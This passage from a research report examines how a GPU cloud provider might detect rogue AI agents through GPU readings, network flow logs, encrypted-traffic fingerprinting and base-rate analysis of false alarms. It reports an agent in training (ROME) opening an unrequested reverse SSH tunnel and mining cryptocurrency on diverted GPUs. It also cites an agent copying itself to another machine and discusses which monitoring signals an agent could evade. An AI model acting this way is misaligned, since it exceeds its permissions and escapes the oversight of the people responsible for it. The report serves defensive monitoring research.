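Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls the software running on the operating system but not the operating system itself. This describes a container service well. On a marketplace, however, private owners run the machines and would have to send the GPU measurements to the company that holds the account records.

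The assumption fails for many virtual machines, where the GPU driver runs inside the customer's own system. Google can measure power, activity and temperature from outside that system on some of its machines, but neither study tested its classifier on those readings alone. Rahman and Tajdari used all nine measurements, and Gargiulo and Kulp used only power but sampled it at least 38,000 times a second.

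| Type of rental | The nine readings | Power measured from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container | Yes, through the host's driver | Possible with added equipment |
| Virtual machine | Usually only with software inside the customer's machine | On some hardware, such as Google's |
| Whole server | Only with the customer's cooperation, or through special hardware | Yes, for the server as a whole |
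| Hosted model endpoint | Yes, but the provider already knows the model | Yes, but unnecessary |

Confidential computing can further restrict what the provider sees. It slows most language-model requests on NVIDIA's H100 generation by less than 7 percent, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

Some operators already monitor their GPUs. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes a dashboard that displays readings from NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring software to help keep the hardware of the MOC, a shared research cloud, stable and efficient. A commercial provider with a similar system would have most of the data it needed for a trial. It might have to keep the readings for longer, and it might also have to store them at finer intervals, because a five-minute average would hide an agent's bursts and pauses.

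A power meter on the server is the simplest alternative. In Rahman and Tajdari's test with a desktop computer and a smart plug, power at the wall generally followed the GPU's own power reading, with a correlation of about 0.9 for ordinary workloads. A meter would work best when one customer rents the whole server, because if eight customers each rent one of its GPUs, it shows only their combined power.

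Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem by measuring a single card, but it has to clamp around a power cable. Many A100s and H100s are modules that draw power through a circuit board, so a provider would need a different sensor for them. It would also need a sensor for every GPU it wanted to monitor, and the resulting label would be the same for nearly all of its inference customers.

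## What network traffic reveals about a workload

An agent can run its model privately on a rented GPU, but it can't read a website, send an email or copy itself to another machine without using the provider's network. The provider can usually see where this traffic goes and how much there is, but encryption hides most of the content.

### Flow records and DNS logs

A flow record gives the addresses, times and volume of a connection, with separate packet and byte counts for each direction. It also gives port numbers, which suggest the type of service, such as 443 for websites or 22 for remote logins.

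Flow records take little storage because they leave out most of the detail. A flow log might reduce a 54 GB download, which arrives in roughly 36 million packets, to a few dozen lines. Those lines omit the size and timing of each packet, which most research on encrypted traffic depends on.

Domain name system (DNS) logs add site names to the addresses in flow records. Before a program connects to a website, it normally looks up the site's numerical address through DNS, and the log records which machine looked up which name and when. The names help identify the site because thousands of sites share the addresses of a few large delivery networks. A flow record might show only that 54 GB came from one of those networks, while the DNS log shows that the machine looked up the name of a library of open-weight models a second earlier.

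A provider gets DNS logs only from machines that use its own DNS service, and many customers use another service for speed or privacy. The large clouds often offer flow and DNS logs as features that customers can switch on, but publish little about what logs they keep for their own use.

### The traffic of an agent that runs its own model

The first large flow would usually be the model download. Its size indicates the model's size better than GPU memory use does, because vLLM fills most of the memory whatever model it runs. But a 54 GB download could be a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits or a 54-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Any other customer who downloads the same files produces the same flow, and the flow may not appear if the provider keeps popular models on its own storage.

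An agent that copies itself to another machine may upload its own model files. The larger model in Palisade's experiments did this, sending about 119 GB. Such an upload is less common among ordinary inference customers, most of whom download models and upload comparatively little. Exceptions include teams that change providers, back up a model or publish one. There would be no such upload if the agent's new copy downloaded the model from a public library.

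A machine running an agent may also receive connections from few addresses, because its model serves only the agent, whereas a public chatbot receives connections from many. Batch jobs and evaluation runs also receive few. Even if no person ever logs in remotely, that is weak evidence of a rogue agent, because the owner of a personal assistant may send it instructions through a messaging app. The rented machine opens the connection to the messaging service, so the flow records show no incoming connection from the owner.

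Outbound traffic depends on what the agent is doing. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, averaging 89 flows and 33 MB per run. Coding and data tasks produced about 40 flows per run, and tasks in interactive applications about 219. Fetching a web page produced a DNS lookup followed by a download. A web search in Claude Code produced mostly traffic to the model's servers, because the program passes searches to them. A self-hosted agent would have to contact a search service some other way, so its searches might be easier to see.

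The table lists each pattern with the ordinary customers who also produce it. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured how often rogue agents produce these patterns.

| Pattern in the logs | Why a rogue agent might produce it | Who else does | Value for finding a rogue agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large download from a model library | Setting up its model | Nearly everyone who runs an open-weight model | Very low |
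| Few inbound connections | Its model serves only the agent | Batch jobs, evaluation runs, personal assistants | Low |
| Calls to many websites | Research or paid work | Web scrapers, authorised research agents | Low |
| Frequent use of code hosts | Installing or writing software | Developers and their coding agents | Low |
| Logins to many other machines | Managing servers or breaking into them | System administrators, security testers | Moderate |
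| Lookups of other GPU clouds' rental services | Finding another machine | Customers comparing prices, authorised agents | Moderate |
| Large upload to a machine at another provider | Copying itself | Teams moving or backing up a model | Moderate |

The last two patterns would be more informative together, especially if the second machine then began the same kind of work. But if the agent copies itself to a different cloud, each provider sees only one end of the transfer.

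Flow records could also help a provider interpret changes in GPU load over time. Much of an agent's network traffic should occur while its GPU is idle, whereas a busy public endpoint uses the network and GPU at the same time. Flow records that each cover a minute or more would probably make this difference hard to see.

### Traffic that never leaves the machine

If the agent program and its model run on the same rented machine, the traffic between them doesn't reach the provider's network. The program sends its requests over the loopback interface, which connects the computer to itself. A very active agent that wrote 5 million tokens a day would produce about 23 MB of text, and the provider would see only the parts that the agent sent to other machines.

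*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that shared one locally hosted model. The traffic between the agents and the model stayed inside the machine, so the researchers had to record it on the loopback interface. A cloud provider normally has no access to that interface, at least with a virtual machine.

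If the agent program runs on a separate server and calls the rented GPU, the provider can see the traffic between them. The GPU then looks like a private endpoint with one regular user, which is how many developers use self-hosted models. The provider could in principle use traffic analysis, which infers what an encrypted connection carries from the size, timing and direction of its packets.

### What encrypted replies reveal

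Language models leak information this way because most services stream their replies, sending each token, or a few tokens, as soon as the model has produced them. The usual web encryption hides the text but adds only a small constant to its length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + constant

An observer of network traffic can estimate the length of each piece of text a model sends. The gaps between packets show how quickly the model produced it. In an earlier experiment cited by *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of a model's responses and infer the topic of 53 percent.

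*Whisper Leak*, a study by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one subject. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to separate the two groups using only packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the target question held back from training.

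The main measure summarises the classifiers' precision across all possible true-positive rates, with 100 percent as a perfect score. In the best configuration for each model, the classifiers scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71 percent, on a small Amazon model.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected the classifier's precision if only one conversation in 10,001 were about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier could find 20 percent of the target conversations with a projected precision of 100 percent. When it had to find half of them, projected precision stayed at 100 percent for eight of those models and fell to 10.5 percent or less for the other nine.

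The perfect scores are less certain than they appear, and McDonald and Bar Or advise reading them conservatively. Even if a classifier had been tested on all 11,716 unrelated questions without a false alarm, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as one in 3,900, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a search that found 20 percent of the target conversations would have a precision of about 7 percent, with about 13 false alarms for every correct detection.

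Model companies can also weaken the signal by padding replies with random text, sending several tokens together or injecting false packets. Each method lowered the score by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in the researchers' summary tests. Injecting false packets used the most bandwidth, typically doubling or tripling the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added padding.

Topic detection would not help a fraud team much even if it worked perfectly, because a rogue agent has no characteristic topic. Recognising the model is closer to what a provider might want. Pouryousef and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, sending each model 60 prompts, 100 times each. A classifier identified the model from the encrypted traffic with 97.7 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average success rate across the ten models. Guessing would score 10 percent.

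The test included two models built on the same Qwen3-14B base, one with further training for scientific reasoning. The classifier recognised 100 percent of one model's traffic and 96.7 percent of the other's. The two would be hard to tell apart from power and memory readings, but further training changes what a model writes, and that difference shows up in network traffic when the text is streamed.

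The strongest clues came from bursts, or runs of packets in the same direction. Some of those clues may come from the serving software rather than the model. The size of the smallest burst in a reply barely varied for any one model but took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think this could reflect extra data that the server adds. Two customers running the same model with different server settings might therefore have different fingerprints.

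### Fingerprinting agents

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduces AgentPrint, which tries to identify an agent program from the encrypted traffic between the agent and its user. It divides the traffic into short time slices and looks for patterns characteristic of that agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives AgentPrint's F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, as 0.866 out of 1.

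A provider couldn't apply AgentPrint unchanged to its customers. The researchers chose prompts to bring out each agent's distinctive behaviour, because arbitrary requests often led to generic exchanges. They also watched the connection between the agent and its user, and a rogue agent doesn't have a user in the ordinary sense.

A simpler clue comes from the start of an encrypted connection, when the two computers agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The options the client offers tend to reveal which software library opened the connection. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) cites work that uses these details to separate bots from people. This distinction has little value on a GPU cloud, because almost all of the traffic leaving a rented server comes from programs.

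Li and colleagues tested whether traffic shows that an agent is doing something malicious, which is closer to a fraud team's question. They tried 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on 209 runs, 20 of them malicious. The malicious runs covered web attacks, the writing of attack code and attempts to escape a restricted environment.

All 13 were more than 90 percent accurate, but seven missed more than half of the malicious runs. The table shows three of them in more detail.

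| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs found | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never raise an alarm | 90.4% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 189 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 189 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 189 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 189 |

FlowLens is perhaps the most relevant to a provider because it works from compact statistics about each flow. Deep Fingerprinting did much better, but it uses the sequence of packets, which an ordinary flow log doesn't keep.

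Four methods caught nearly all of the web attacks but none of the other two kinds of misuse. Scanning a website and probing it for weaknesses creates unusual traffic. An agent that writes attack code produces much the same traffic as one that writes ordinary code, because the harm is in the text it writes.

These results don't measure how well rogue agents can be detected, because the researchers instructed every agent, including the malicious ones. A rogue agent that did honest translation work would also count as harmless.

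### From the laboratory to a provider's network

Li and colleagues also ran a test that happens to resemble the case of a self-hosted agent. Their agents used remote models, and in at least two of the five types of task, more than half of the traffic went to the model's servers. When the researchers removed those calls, eight methods identified the type of task with 39 to 63 percent accuracy, compared with about 33 percent for always choosing the most common type. The remaining traffic still contained some information about the task, but not enough to sort customers reliably into even five broad groups.

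The classifiers in these experiments were also tested only on models they had been trained to identify. A classifier that can only choose among those models will mislabel traffic from any other. Pouryousef and colleagues trained theirs on labelled traffic from every model in the test, and accuracy fell from 98.5 to 92 percent as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 20. A GPU cloud's customers could be running any of thousands of models. Bollinger and colleagues cite a count of 8,608 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face just for versions with weakened safety training.

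Changes in how a model is used reduce accuracy more. Adding instructions around the prompts cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. In the experiments with teams of agents, a classifier recognised the team's task 83 percent of the time when the agents were organised as they were in its training data, and 52 percent when they weren't. Customers change their prompts and agent programs all the time without trying to hide anything.

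The recordings were also tidier than real traffic. Researchers knew when each conversation or run began and ended. A provider would have to infer this from the traffic of a machine that might be downloading software, answering several users and making backups at once. The provider would also need to record individual packets, at least for the accounts it wanted to examine.

The provider has an advantage over these classifiers because it knows the traffic's destinations. Both Li et al. and Pouryousef et al. hid the network addresses so that their classifiers couldn't rely on them. Knowing that a machine contacted the login ports of 400 other servers is probably more useful to a fraud team than any subtle pattern in packet timing.

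### What the interviewed experts would watch

Bollinger and colleagues used the literature and their 14 interviews to list 12 traces that outsiders might notice. They rated each for how feasible it is to observe and how much an analyst could learn from it. Five rated high for detection value. The table shows the five of the 12 traces that are most relevant to a GPU cloud. The last column is an inference about the provider's position.

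| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value | For a GPU cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | High | Absent if the agent runs its own model |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across infrastructure | Low, but high with regulatory access | High | Partly visible in the provider's own logs |
| Habits in how agents set up servers and choose names | Medium | Medium | Visible in part, and shared with authorised agents |
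| Reports in public AI incident databases | High | Medium | Useful if the report names an address |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Visible, but common among ordinary customers |

The experts prefer watching traffic to inference providers partly because they believe capable models need large installations. One interviewee put the minimum for a leading model at 8 to 16 GPUs, and another said that models on consumer hardware are "really not that smart". But Palisade's self-copying model ran on a single A100, and an agent doesn't need the best model available to keep itself running.

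Bollinger and colleagues estimate that agents running entirely on an operator's own hardware leave almost no traces visible from outside, but a GPU cloud can see the network traffic of the workloads it hosts. One interviewee expected a spreading agent's traffic to look like a swarm of bots. A provider could look for that pattern in its flow records, though most of what it found would probably be ordinary malware.

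Round-the-clock activity got the lowest rating because timing is easy to fake. All three experts asked about timing were sceptical. One described an old contest in which attackers randomise their timing and defenders try to recognise the randomness. Another expected a rogue agent to run only during office hours. The third thought there might be nothing to detect even without disguise, because an agent with no deadline could work through a task in steps that took about as long as a person's.

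Despite these doubts, Bollinger and colleagues conclude that monitoring is worth building now. They argue that outside observers can see more today than they may later, because agents leave fewer external traces as they move from company clouds to hardware their operators control. They also think agents are getting close to having the abilities a rogue agent would need. Much of the work could begin with existing methods, without waiting for new laws or for AI companies to cooperate.

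Bollinger and colleagues suggest giving more weight in the near term to AI systems that exceed their authority inside an organisation than to escaped agents, which they treat as a later threat. They completed the research in twelve weeks and say that nobody has tested their framework on a real case.

A provider also has reason to start collecting traffic records early, because it can't collect them afterwards. If investigators confirmed a rogue agent next year, flow records from this year could show when it arrived and which other accounts behaved the same way. One interviewee said that corporate security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, so they aren't accumulating the examples needed to test a detection method either.

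### The firewall alert at ROME's developers

The clearest published case of network monitoring catching an agent involves ROME, a language model trained to act as an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers early one morning. At the time, ROME was going through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed.

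The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address without being asked to. SSH is the standard tool for logging in to a remote computer. A reverse tunnel starts as an outbound connection but lets the computer at the other end connect back in, so a firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't stop it. The agent also diverted some of the team's GPUs to cryptocurrency mining, which nobody had asked for either.

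The firewall flagged the agent for breaking rules about connections, and it would presumably have flagged a human intruder or malware in the same way. If the agent had only run inference and visited permitted websites, it would not have broken those rules.

The developers also knew what their servers were supposed to be doing and could compare the alerts with a log of the agent's tool calls. A GPU cloud lacks this information. It might see a similar tunnel on an ordinary customer's machine without knowing whether it was authorised, and developers open such tunnels every day to reach their own servers. Mining is easier to recognise, but most of the miners a provider finds are probably people rather than AI agents, some of them using stolen payment cards.

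The ROME case shows that an agent can produce traffic that existing security products flag, even though nobody designed them to look for AI. ROME was not a rogue agent in the sense used here, since a team was responsible for it and could stop the training. The case also can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because the paper reports the behaviour that the firewall and logs exposed, and an agent that broke no firewall rule might have gone unnoticed.

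### Complaints from outside

A provider's first warning sometimes comes from the people who receive a workload's traffic. Public registries list an abuse contact for each block of internet addresses, so anyone who receives spam or notices a scan or break-in attempt can write to the provider responsible. A good report includes the source address, the exact time and a copy of the message or log entry.

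An abuse report can contain evidence that the provider has no other way to get. A flow record shows that a rented machine connected to a mail server, but not what the email said, which the recipient can read. If an agent has been asking strangers for money or passwords, the complaint may include the text of its messages.

Incident reports may matter most for agents that run their own models. Bollinger and colleagues cite Chan and others, who argue that because no company is there to monitor such an agent, reports from those who deal with it may be the only outside record of what it did. But somebody has to notice the agent, understand what they are seeing and decide to report it. Most people who receive a fraudulent email delete it, and those who complain usually don't know whether a person or a program wrote it.

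Ordinary customers attract complaints too. Security researchers scan the internet for vulnerable machines, companies scrape websites faster than their owners like, and criminals break into customers' servers and send spam from them. Many complaints come from automated sensors that flag any unexpected connection. A complaint therefore usually means that a machine did something unwelcome, but it is weak evidence that a rogue agent was responsible.

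A complaint can also point to the wrong party. If an agent broke into a customer's server and operated from it, as in Palisade's demonstration, complaints would list the customer's address. Cloud providers also reassign addresses, sometimes within hours, so a complaint without an exact time may lead to whoever rented the machine next. On a marketplace where several containers share one address, the provider may also need the port number.

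Complaints also arrive slowly. An agent can copy itself across several clouds within hours, while a victim might not read the relevant log until the following week. By then the first machine may no longer exist, and complaints about copies on other clouds will have gone to those providers. A provider that keeps flow records long enough can at least check which machines the reported one contacted, and whether any of them are also on its own cloud.

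## How many false alarms to expect

Legitimate customers produce every signal described so far, so a provider that screens all its accounts will flag some legitimate ones by mistake. The number of false alarms depends mainly on the test's false-positive rate and how many accounts the provider screens.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an analyst's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

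odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives the odds before the signal. For a test that either flags an account or doesn't, the likelihood ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate.

Suppose that 100,000 accounts run inference on one to eight GPUs, which is near the top of the earlier range for RunPod alone, and that rogue agents control 10 of them. Suppose also that a test flags 90 percent of rogue accounts and 3.06 percent of legitimate ones. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training at that 3.06 percent rate, but a real test would probably do worse because telling one inference customer from another is harder. The other inputs are assumptions.

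The odds before the test are 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3.06, or about 29. Multiplying the two gives the odds after a positive result, about 29 to 10,000, or 1 to 340.

Counting accounts gives the same answer. The test flags 9 of the 10 rogue accounts and about 3,060 of the 99,990 legitimate ones. Nine correct alerts out of 3,069 is a precision of about 0.3 percent.

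The probability that a flagged account is a rogue agent depends on how rare rogue agents are, as well as on the test's false-positive rate. An analyst who knows that the test clears 97 percent of legitimate customers, and concludes that a flagged account is 97 percent likely to be a rogue agent, has ignored that rarity. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, identifies the mistake of treating a low false-positive rate as a high probability of guilt as the prosecutor's fallacy.

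If a better test had a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and still found 90 percent of the agents, it would flag about 100 legitimate accounts, and precision would rise to about 8 percent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a workload is training, and they expect that a cloud provider would set a high threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. But with a higher threshold, a classifier usually misses more of its targets. If the test found only 50 percent of the agents at the same false-positive rate, precision would be less than 5 percent.

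For half of the alerts to be correct, the likelihood ratio has to be about 10,000. With a 90 percent true-positive rate, that means a false-positive rate of about 0.009 percent, or nine mistakes among the 99,990 legitimate accounts. Even if the provider could recognise the rogue agent's model, and only one legitimate customer in 1,000 ran the same model, the ratio would be at most 1,000. It would also be difficult to prove that a test's false-positive rate is this low. To be 95 percent confident, the provider would have to run the test on about 33,000 accounts known to be legitimate without a single false alarm.

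### If rogue agents are rarer or more common

Nobody knows how many rogue agents rent GPUs, so the table shows the same test with different numbers of rogue accounts among the 100,000. The true-positive rate is 90 percent throughout.

| Rogue accounts | Rogue accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged at 3.06% | Precision at 3.06% | Precision at 0.1% | False-positive rate needed for even odds |
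| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3,060 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 10 | 9 | 3,060 | 0.3% | 8% | 0.009% |
| 100 | 90 | 3,057 | 2.9% | 47% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 3,029 | 23% | 90% | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row. A provider with no rogue agents would still get about 3,060 alerts, and it could not tell from the total that all of them were false. Chance could easily move the total by 50 in either direction, which is enough to hide nine real detections.

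The usefulness of a test therefore depends on how many rogue agents are using the service, which the provider doesn't know. With a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, nine in ten alerts would be correct if there were 1,000 rogue agents, but fewer than one in 100 would be correct if there were only one.

The provider's size matters less. At the central estimate of 17,000 matching accounts for RunPod, the same base rate would mean one or two rogue agents and about 520 false alarms, so precision would still be 0.3 percent.

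Pollanen's formula gives the largest population that a test can usefully screen. With ten rogue agents and a 3.06 percent false-positive rate, half of the alerts would be correct only if the agents were hidden among about 294 legitimate accounts. Screening can't reduce the pool to so few accounts, but a search that starts from a lead sometimes can.

### The analysts' workload

If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert, checking the 3,060 false alarms would take 1,020 hours. One person would have to work full-time for about six months to find nine agents. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, checking all the alerts would take about 36 hours, or four hours for each agent found.

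The 20 minutes is an assumption, but bank records suggest it is reasonable. In a review of 11 American banks, the US Government Accountability Office described a community bank that examined about 7,000 alerts for money laundering and other suspicious activity in 2018. The bank opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports with the government, at an average cost of $4,088 per report. The total cost of the reports works out to about $5 per alert. If staff time cost $50 an hour, the average alert took about six minutes.

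A few cases take much longer. Another bank in the review spent about 80 hours on each of its two reports, both about possible fraud against older customers. An analyst could probably dismiss an ordinary start-up in a few minutes, but might need days to establish that nobody was responsible for an account. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the analyst recognises every rogue agent immediately.

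### Repeating the sweep every day

A single sweep would miss an agent that started the next day, so a provider might want to run the test daily. How many more false alarms this would produce depends on whether the test wrongly flags the same customers each time.

If the test flagged the same 3,060 legitimate accounts every day, analysts could clear them once and ignore later alerts about them unless something changed. If each day's mistakes were independent instead, the provider would get 3,060 new false alarms every day and need about 128 analysts to handle them. In that case, the test would flag 61 percent of all legitimate customers at least once within 30 days.

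The first case is probably closer to the truth, because most customers do similar work from one day to the next. Pollanen offers a heuristic for observations that are correlated over time. If the correlation lasts about 30 days, a year of daily observations counts as only about six independent ones. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, six independent sweeps would flag about 17,000 legitimate accounts over the year, enough work for about three full-time analysts. At 0.1 percent, they would flag about 600. Pollanen has not tested his predictions on a working surveillance system.

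Repeating the test also helps detection less than it might seem to, because an agent that escapes one day by resembling a batch job will probably escape the next day for the same reason.

Rahman and Tajdari measured the borrowed 3.06 percent on 30-second windows of GPU readings rather than on accounts. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so if the errors were spread evenly, each non-training customer would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A rule that reacted to any single alarm would flag nearly every customer within half a day.

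A provider would need a rule for whole accounts, such as flagging those where the classifier gives the same answer for most of the day. This would remove almost all scattered errors, but not those caused by a customer's normal work, which would recur all day. The false alarm rate for accounts could therefore be far below 3.06 percent or close to it, and only a test on real customers would show which.

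### How signals combine

No single signal comes near a likelihood ratio of 10,000, but several together might reach it. If signals are independent, their ratios multiply, so two signals with ratios of 10 and 20 give a combined ratio of 200.

Two signals are independent here if legitimate customers who show one are no more likely than other legitimate customers to show the second, and the same is true among rogue agents. Many account signals are not independent. For example, a VPN and a foreign card often appear together because the customer lives abroad. The following percentages are invented to show how much difference this makes.

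| | Rogue agents | Legitimate customers | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPN | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Foreign card | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Both, if independent | 18% | 2% | 9 |
| Both, if half of the legitimate foreign-card customers use a VPN | 18% | 5% | 3.6 |

Once the analyst knows about the VPN, the foreign card raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2, not 3. Multiplying the two separate ratios would overstate the odds by a factor of 2.5. To avoid this, a fraud team has to measure how common the second signal is among customers who show the first.

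A provider that simply counts warning signs would also get more false alarms each time it added a sign to its risk score without raising the threshold. Pollanen imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about one in 30 decillion. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

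Some customers would also get more false alarms than others. In another of Pollanen's examples, a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. People who match each attribute 0.5 percent of the time have a 1.4 percent chance of a false alarm, while people who match each one 2 percent of the time have a 32 percent chance. The second group is four times as likely to match each attribute but 23 times as likely to be flagged. On a GPU cloud, that group might be customers who work across borders, like the founder in Lagos.

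### A worked combination

The best combinations of signals draw on different kinds of data, because one fact about a customer is then less likely to trigger them all. The example below uses one signal each from the account, the GPU and the network. All the percentages are fairly optimistic guesses.

| Signal | Rogue agents | Legitimate customers | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays with cryptocurrency | 30% | 5% | 6 |
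| No long waits for a person in several days of GPU readings | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Uploads a model-sized file to a machine at another provider | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |

If the signals are independent, their ratios multiply to 6 × 8 × 40 = 1,920. Showing all three raises an account's odds of being a rogue agent from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 5, or a 16 percent chance. That is more than 50 times the precision of the single test in the first example.

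Unfortunately, few agents would show all three signals. The provider can catch more of them by accepting fewer signals, but this lets in many more legitimate customers:

| Rule | Rogue accounts found, out of 10 | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one signal | 8.9 | 14,900 | 0.06% |
| At least two signals | 3.6 | 570 | 0.6% |
| All three signals | 0.5 | 2.5 | 16% |

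The strictest rule creates about an hour of work for an analyst per sweep and has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten agents. The loosest rule finds nearly all of them but flags 15 percent of legitimate customers.

A more careful score would also count the absence of a signal as evidence. Under these assumptions, an account that always pays by card is slightly less likely to be a rogue agent, with a ratio of about 0.7. A GPU that often sits idle until a person responds has a ratio of about 0.2, so one long pause each evening would offset much of the suspicion from the other two signals.

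Even these three signals may not be fully independent. A company that runs jobs unattended may be more likely than others to move its models between providers. If 2 percent, rather than 0.5 percent, of the legitimate customers who show the first two signals also make such uploads, the network signal's ratio drops from 40 to 10. The strictest rule would then flag ten legitimate accounts instead of two or three, and its precision would fall below 5 percent.

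The 100,000 accounts are already the ones that run inference, so using the GPU classifier's "not training" label again would count the same evidence twice.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful an automatic detector of computer intrusions can be.

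He imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects about ten records. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70 percent of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58 percent of its alarms would be real. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

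One person might have time to check 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing it carefully. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If the same is true of fraud analysts, they might dismiss the nine real agents among 3,069 alerts after a quick glance.

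Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times too high, and the worst were systems that look for unusual behaviour. Some systems that look for signatures of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement, although in the largest test their detection rates fell sharply on attacks they had not seen before. Without confirmed rogue agents to write signatures from, a GPU cloud has to look for unusual behaviour, the approach with the worse record.

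Axelsson acknowledged that his figures were assumptions too. Real security teams seem to do much better than his worst cases. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that put false positives at 20 to 32 percent, apparently as a share of alerts. These results are compatible with his argument, because attempted attacks on the internet are common, and a higher base rate means a smaller share of any detector's alerts are false. A provider can't expect the same advantage unless rogue agents become common too.

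*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) keeps this argument and adds that researchers should study false positives as closely as successful detections. For a GPU cloud, this would mean finding out which customers a test wrongly flags and why. The test is easier to fix if its false alarms all come from evaluation runs than if they are scattered across many kinds of work.

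### Comparison with financial screening

Banks and payment companies also screen huge numbers of customers for rare wrongdoing. Their results show how well this works with better data than a GPU cloud provider has and with many confirmed cases.

Card fraud is the closest match to the first worked example. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) tested models on card transactions from a bank. The best model had a false-positive rate of 2.96 percent and caught at least 89 percent of the fraud, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 30. The ratio in the worked example is almost the same, but 41 percent of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 0.3 percent in the example.

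The difference comes from the base rate. The published figures imply that about one transaction in 44 in the test was fraudulent. Figures for the simpler model in the same study imply the same rate, so the inference is fairly safe. Fraud is normally much rarer. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* puts it at about one in 1,000 online payments, and at that rate the better model's precision would be about 3 percent.

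Stripe, a payment company, says in *How we built it* that its Radar system wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. If Radar also caught 90 percent of fraud, about half of its blocks would be correct. Stripe has a strong interest in reporting a low figure, and it admits in *Payment fraud detection* that companies find it hard to measure the false-positive rate precisely. When a payment is blocked, nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it.

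Money-laundering checks are more like the search for rogue agents, because investigators rarely learn for certain whether an alert was right. The usual measure of accuracy is the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report to the government, but such a report records only a suspicion.

| Screening | Base rate | False-positive rate | Share of alerts that led somewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
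| Card fraud, simpler model | About 2.3%, inferred | 8.9% | 19% were fraud |
| Card fraud, better model | About 2.3%, inferred | 2.96% | 41% were fraud |
| Money laundering, large US banks in 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | 4% became reports |
| Money laundering, one community bank in 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | 0.1% became reports |
| Rogue agents, worked example | 0.01%, assumed | 3.06%, borrowed | 0.3% would be rogue agents |

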